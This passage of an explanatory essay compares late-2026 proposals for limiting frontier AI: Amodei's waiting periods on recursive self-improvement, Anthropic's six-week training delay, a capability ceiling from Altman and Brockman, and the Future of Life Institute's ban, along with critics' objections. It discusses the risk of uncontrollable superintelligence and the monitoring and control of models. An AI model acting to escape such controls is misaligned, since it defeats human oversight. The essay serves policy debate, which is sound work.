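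*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed OpenAI's post on the same day, 30 November, and outlined legislation. The outline covers risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model. During that time, the company could use the model for safety work but not to improve its successors. Amodei compared the speed limit to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

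To control the overall pace, Amodei would have regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is close to OpenAI's second principle. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power and would let a qualified agency set them, but does not say what they should be. He does not ask for a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

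Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model on its own, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if Amodei isn't satisfied by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the delay freed staff for security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants Congress to require.

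Six weeks matters in this industry, where Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work four times as fast as they could unaided, and the new one six times. In a 14-day wait they do 56 days' worth of unaided work instead of 84, a difference they could make up in under five days with the new model. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would set them back about 30 days. The main benefit of waiting may be that people can study the model before researchers use it to develop the next one.

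The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait per generation of Claude absurdly small. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations, in which case the waits would total 84 days. He compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. The driver proposes to slow to 85, but Häggström wants the car to stop.

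### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Poll answers about unfamiliar technology depend a good deal on the wording, but few respondents supported fast, unregulated development under any description.

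The statement would still allow companies to build other kinds of AI, such as programs that detect tumours or design proteins, and the prohibition could end if both conditions were met. MIRI's leaders also want work on superintelligence to stop, and they give reasons to think the first condition is far from being met.

A prohibition is hard to define because a company does not know exactly what a model can do until it has trained it. A law that forbade only finished superintelligence would come too late, so governments would have to forbid some earlier step, such as training runs above a certain size. Every such substitute has gaps. A limit on computing power, for example, would miss gains from better algorithms, which Amodei's thresholds and Pachocki's scores are meant to catch. A prohibition would therefore need much the same measurements as a ceiling, at least for models close to the prohibited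 level.

Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Supporters of a ban can answer that he already wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety, and that a government willing to accept inspectors to slow AI might accept them to stop it, although a government that thinks it is ahead would give up more by stopping than by slowing down.

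### A ceiling, a slower pace or a ban

| | Ceiling (Altman and Brockman) | Slower pace (Amodei) | Ban (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | How capable AI may be for now | How soon companies can build and use more capable models | Any development of superintelligence |
| When the restriction eases | When developers show they can monitor and control their models | After a waiting period, or when safety has caught up | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
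| Who would enforce it | Not stated | A government agency and licensed testers | Governments, by means the statement leaves open |
| What may continue meanwhile | Everything below the limit | Nearly everything, later | AI short of superintelligence |

The choice would affect competitors differently. Suppose three companies had models with scores of 0.74, 0.78 and 0.80, and everyone accepted a limit of 0.70. The leader would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up, so it would have the strongest reason to resist the limit or argue that it had met the conditions for going further. Waiting periods would largely preserve the companies' order. Under a ban, the order would matter much less because no company could legally win the race, although one might still want to stay just short of the limit.

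The three also protect against different dangers. A slower pace helps if safety researchers need more time, for instance a year to develop a better way to monitor models. It does not help if nobody can control a machine far beyond human understanding, however long they study. Altman and Brockman want a ceiling even for perfectly aligned AI because of that possibility. A ban makes the most sense to someone who thinks companies would not recognise the dangerous level before passing it.

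A law could combine these proposals by imposing waiting periods now, setting a level that no company may pass without permission, and requiring both scientific agreement and a public vote before granting that permission. It would include most of what each group asks for, but Amodei would probably object to stopping indefinitely at the set level, and Häggström would object to continuing development until AI reaches that level.

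### Objections to limiting AI at all

The first doubt about any common limit is whether everyone would accept it. Hindustan Times raises this question about Anthropic, now a publicly traded company, and about developers who let anyone download their models. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. A company in a country that had not agreed to the limit could also ignore it, and would gain most by doing so while the others waited.

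Other treaties have survived some cheating, and training a leading model still requires very many specialised chips, which are easier to track than code. Tracking chips becomes less effective as better algorithms let companies get the same result with fewer of them. A limit would probably hold for a few years at the frontier, where only a handful of companies can compete, and then become harder to enforce.

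Critics also say that limits would serve the companies that propose them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that regulation lets laboratories with armies of lawyers write the rules and "close the club" behind them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument and a further objection, that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it.

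Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which protects smaller ones like Argil. It might not protect a company about to reach the frontier, which would then need testers, auditors and permission. The restrictions hurt the leaders most, since a waiting period affects only models that advance the frontier and a ceiling lets followers catch up. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. Amodei would stop the federal government from weakening stricter state rules. But a government that can stop a model can also use that power to favour a company or to demand the model for itself.

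### Objections that the companies do not mean it

Other critics complain that the companies are still building what they warn against. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and wished someone could do something about it. Altman and Brockman wrote in the same post that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

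The blog Tech Trenches makes a more specific case against Anthropic in *Same Song, New Ticker*, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original date for its training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the documents it filed in October for its stock market listing. The company released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November and began trading ten days later. The blog still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

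Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious cost, though Tech Trenches notes that some funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding the company. WPXI also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A six-week delay would undo only a small part of that acceleration.

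The companies reply that no company can solve the problem alone. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, the most powerful models would come from less careful companies. Altman and Brockman use the same reasoning to ask for shared standards. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, and it gives every company a reason to continue whatever the danger. An outsider can therefore learn more from what a company gives up before its rivals agree to anything than from this argument. By that test, Anthropic's six weeks and OpenAI's published scores have some value as evidence, but both companies could have given up more.

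In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's case for a slower pace assumes that careful work can make the risks very small, without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that careful work does solve most problems with present systems, apart from their economic and social effects. Amodei and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether it would also work for a machine much more intelligent than its makers, and evidence from present models cannot fully settle that question.

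OpenAI's proposal has at least led one other company to publish a comparable figure. Mowshowitz has asked Anthropic and Google to do the same. Anthropic may have to wait until its quiet period ends on 14 December 2026, because American securities law restricts what a newly listed company can say. Mowshowitz suspects that shareholders might sue if it then published scores it had left out of its prospectus.
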